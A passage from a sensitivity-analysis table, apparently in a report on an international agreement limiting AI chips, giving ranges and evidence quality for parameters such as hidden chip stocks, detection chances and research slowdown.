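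| Size of the hidden stock | 300,000 to 4.2 million H100e | The team's 80% interval | 5% to 38% | Fair: estimates of smuggling, but none under joint inspection |
| Work left when the deal begins | Two years to three months | Illustrative | 3% to 35% | Fair: good tests of coding, weaker ones of judgement, and much company data secret |
| Yearly chance of detection | 20% to 5% | Illustrative | 2% to 24% | Poor: a few past weapons programmes |
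| Slowdown from a tenfold cut in chips | 8-fold to 3.5-fold | The team's 80% interval | 5% to 26% | Poor: nobody has observed research with plentiful labour and few chips |
| Chance that a state tries | 10% to 90% | Illustrative | 2% to 21% | Very poor: general arguments about incentives |
| Form of the deal | Legal chips grow, stay level or mostly disappear | Proposals by the team and its critics | Direction disputed | Very poor: thought experiments |
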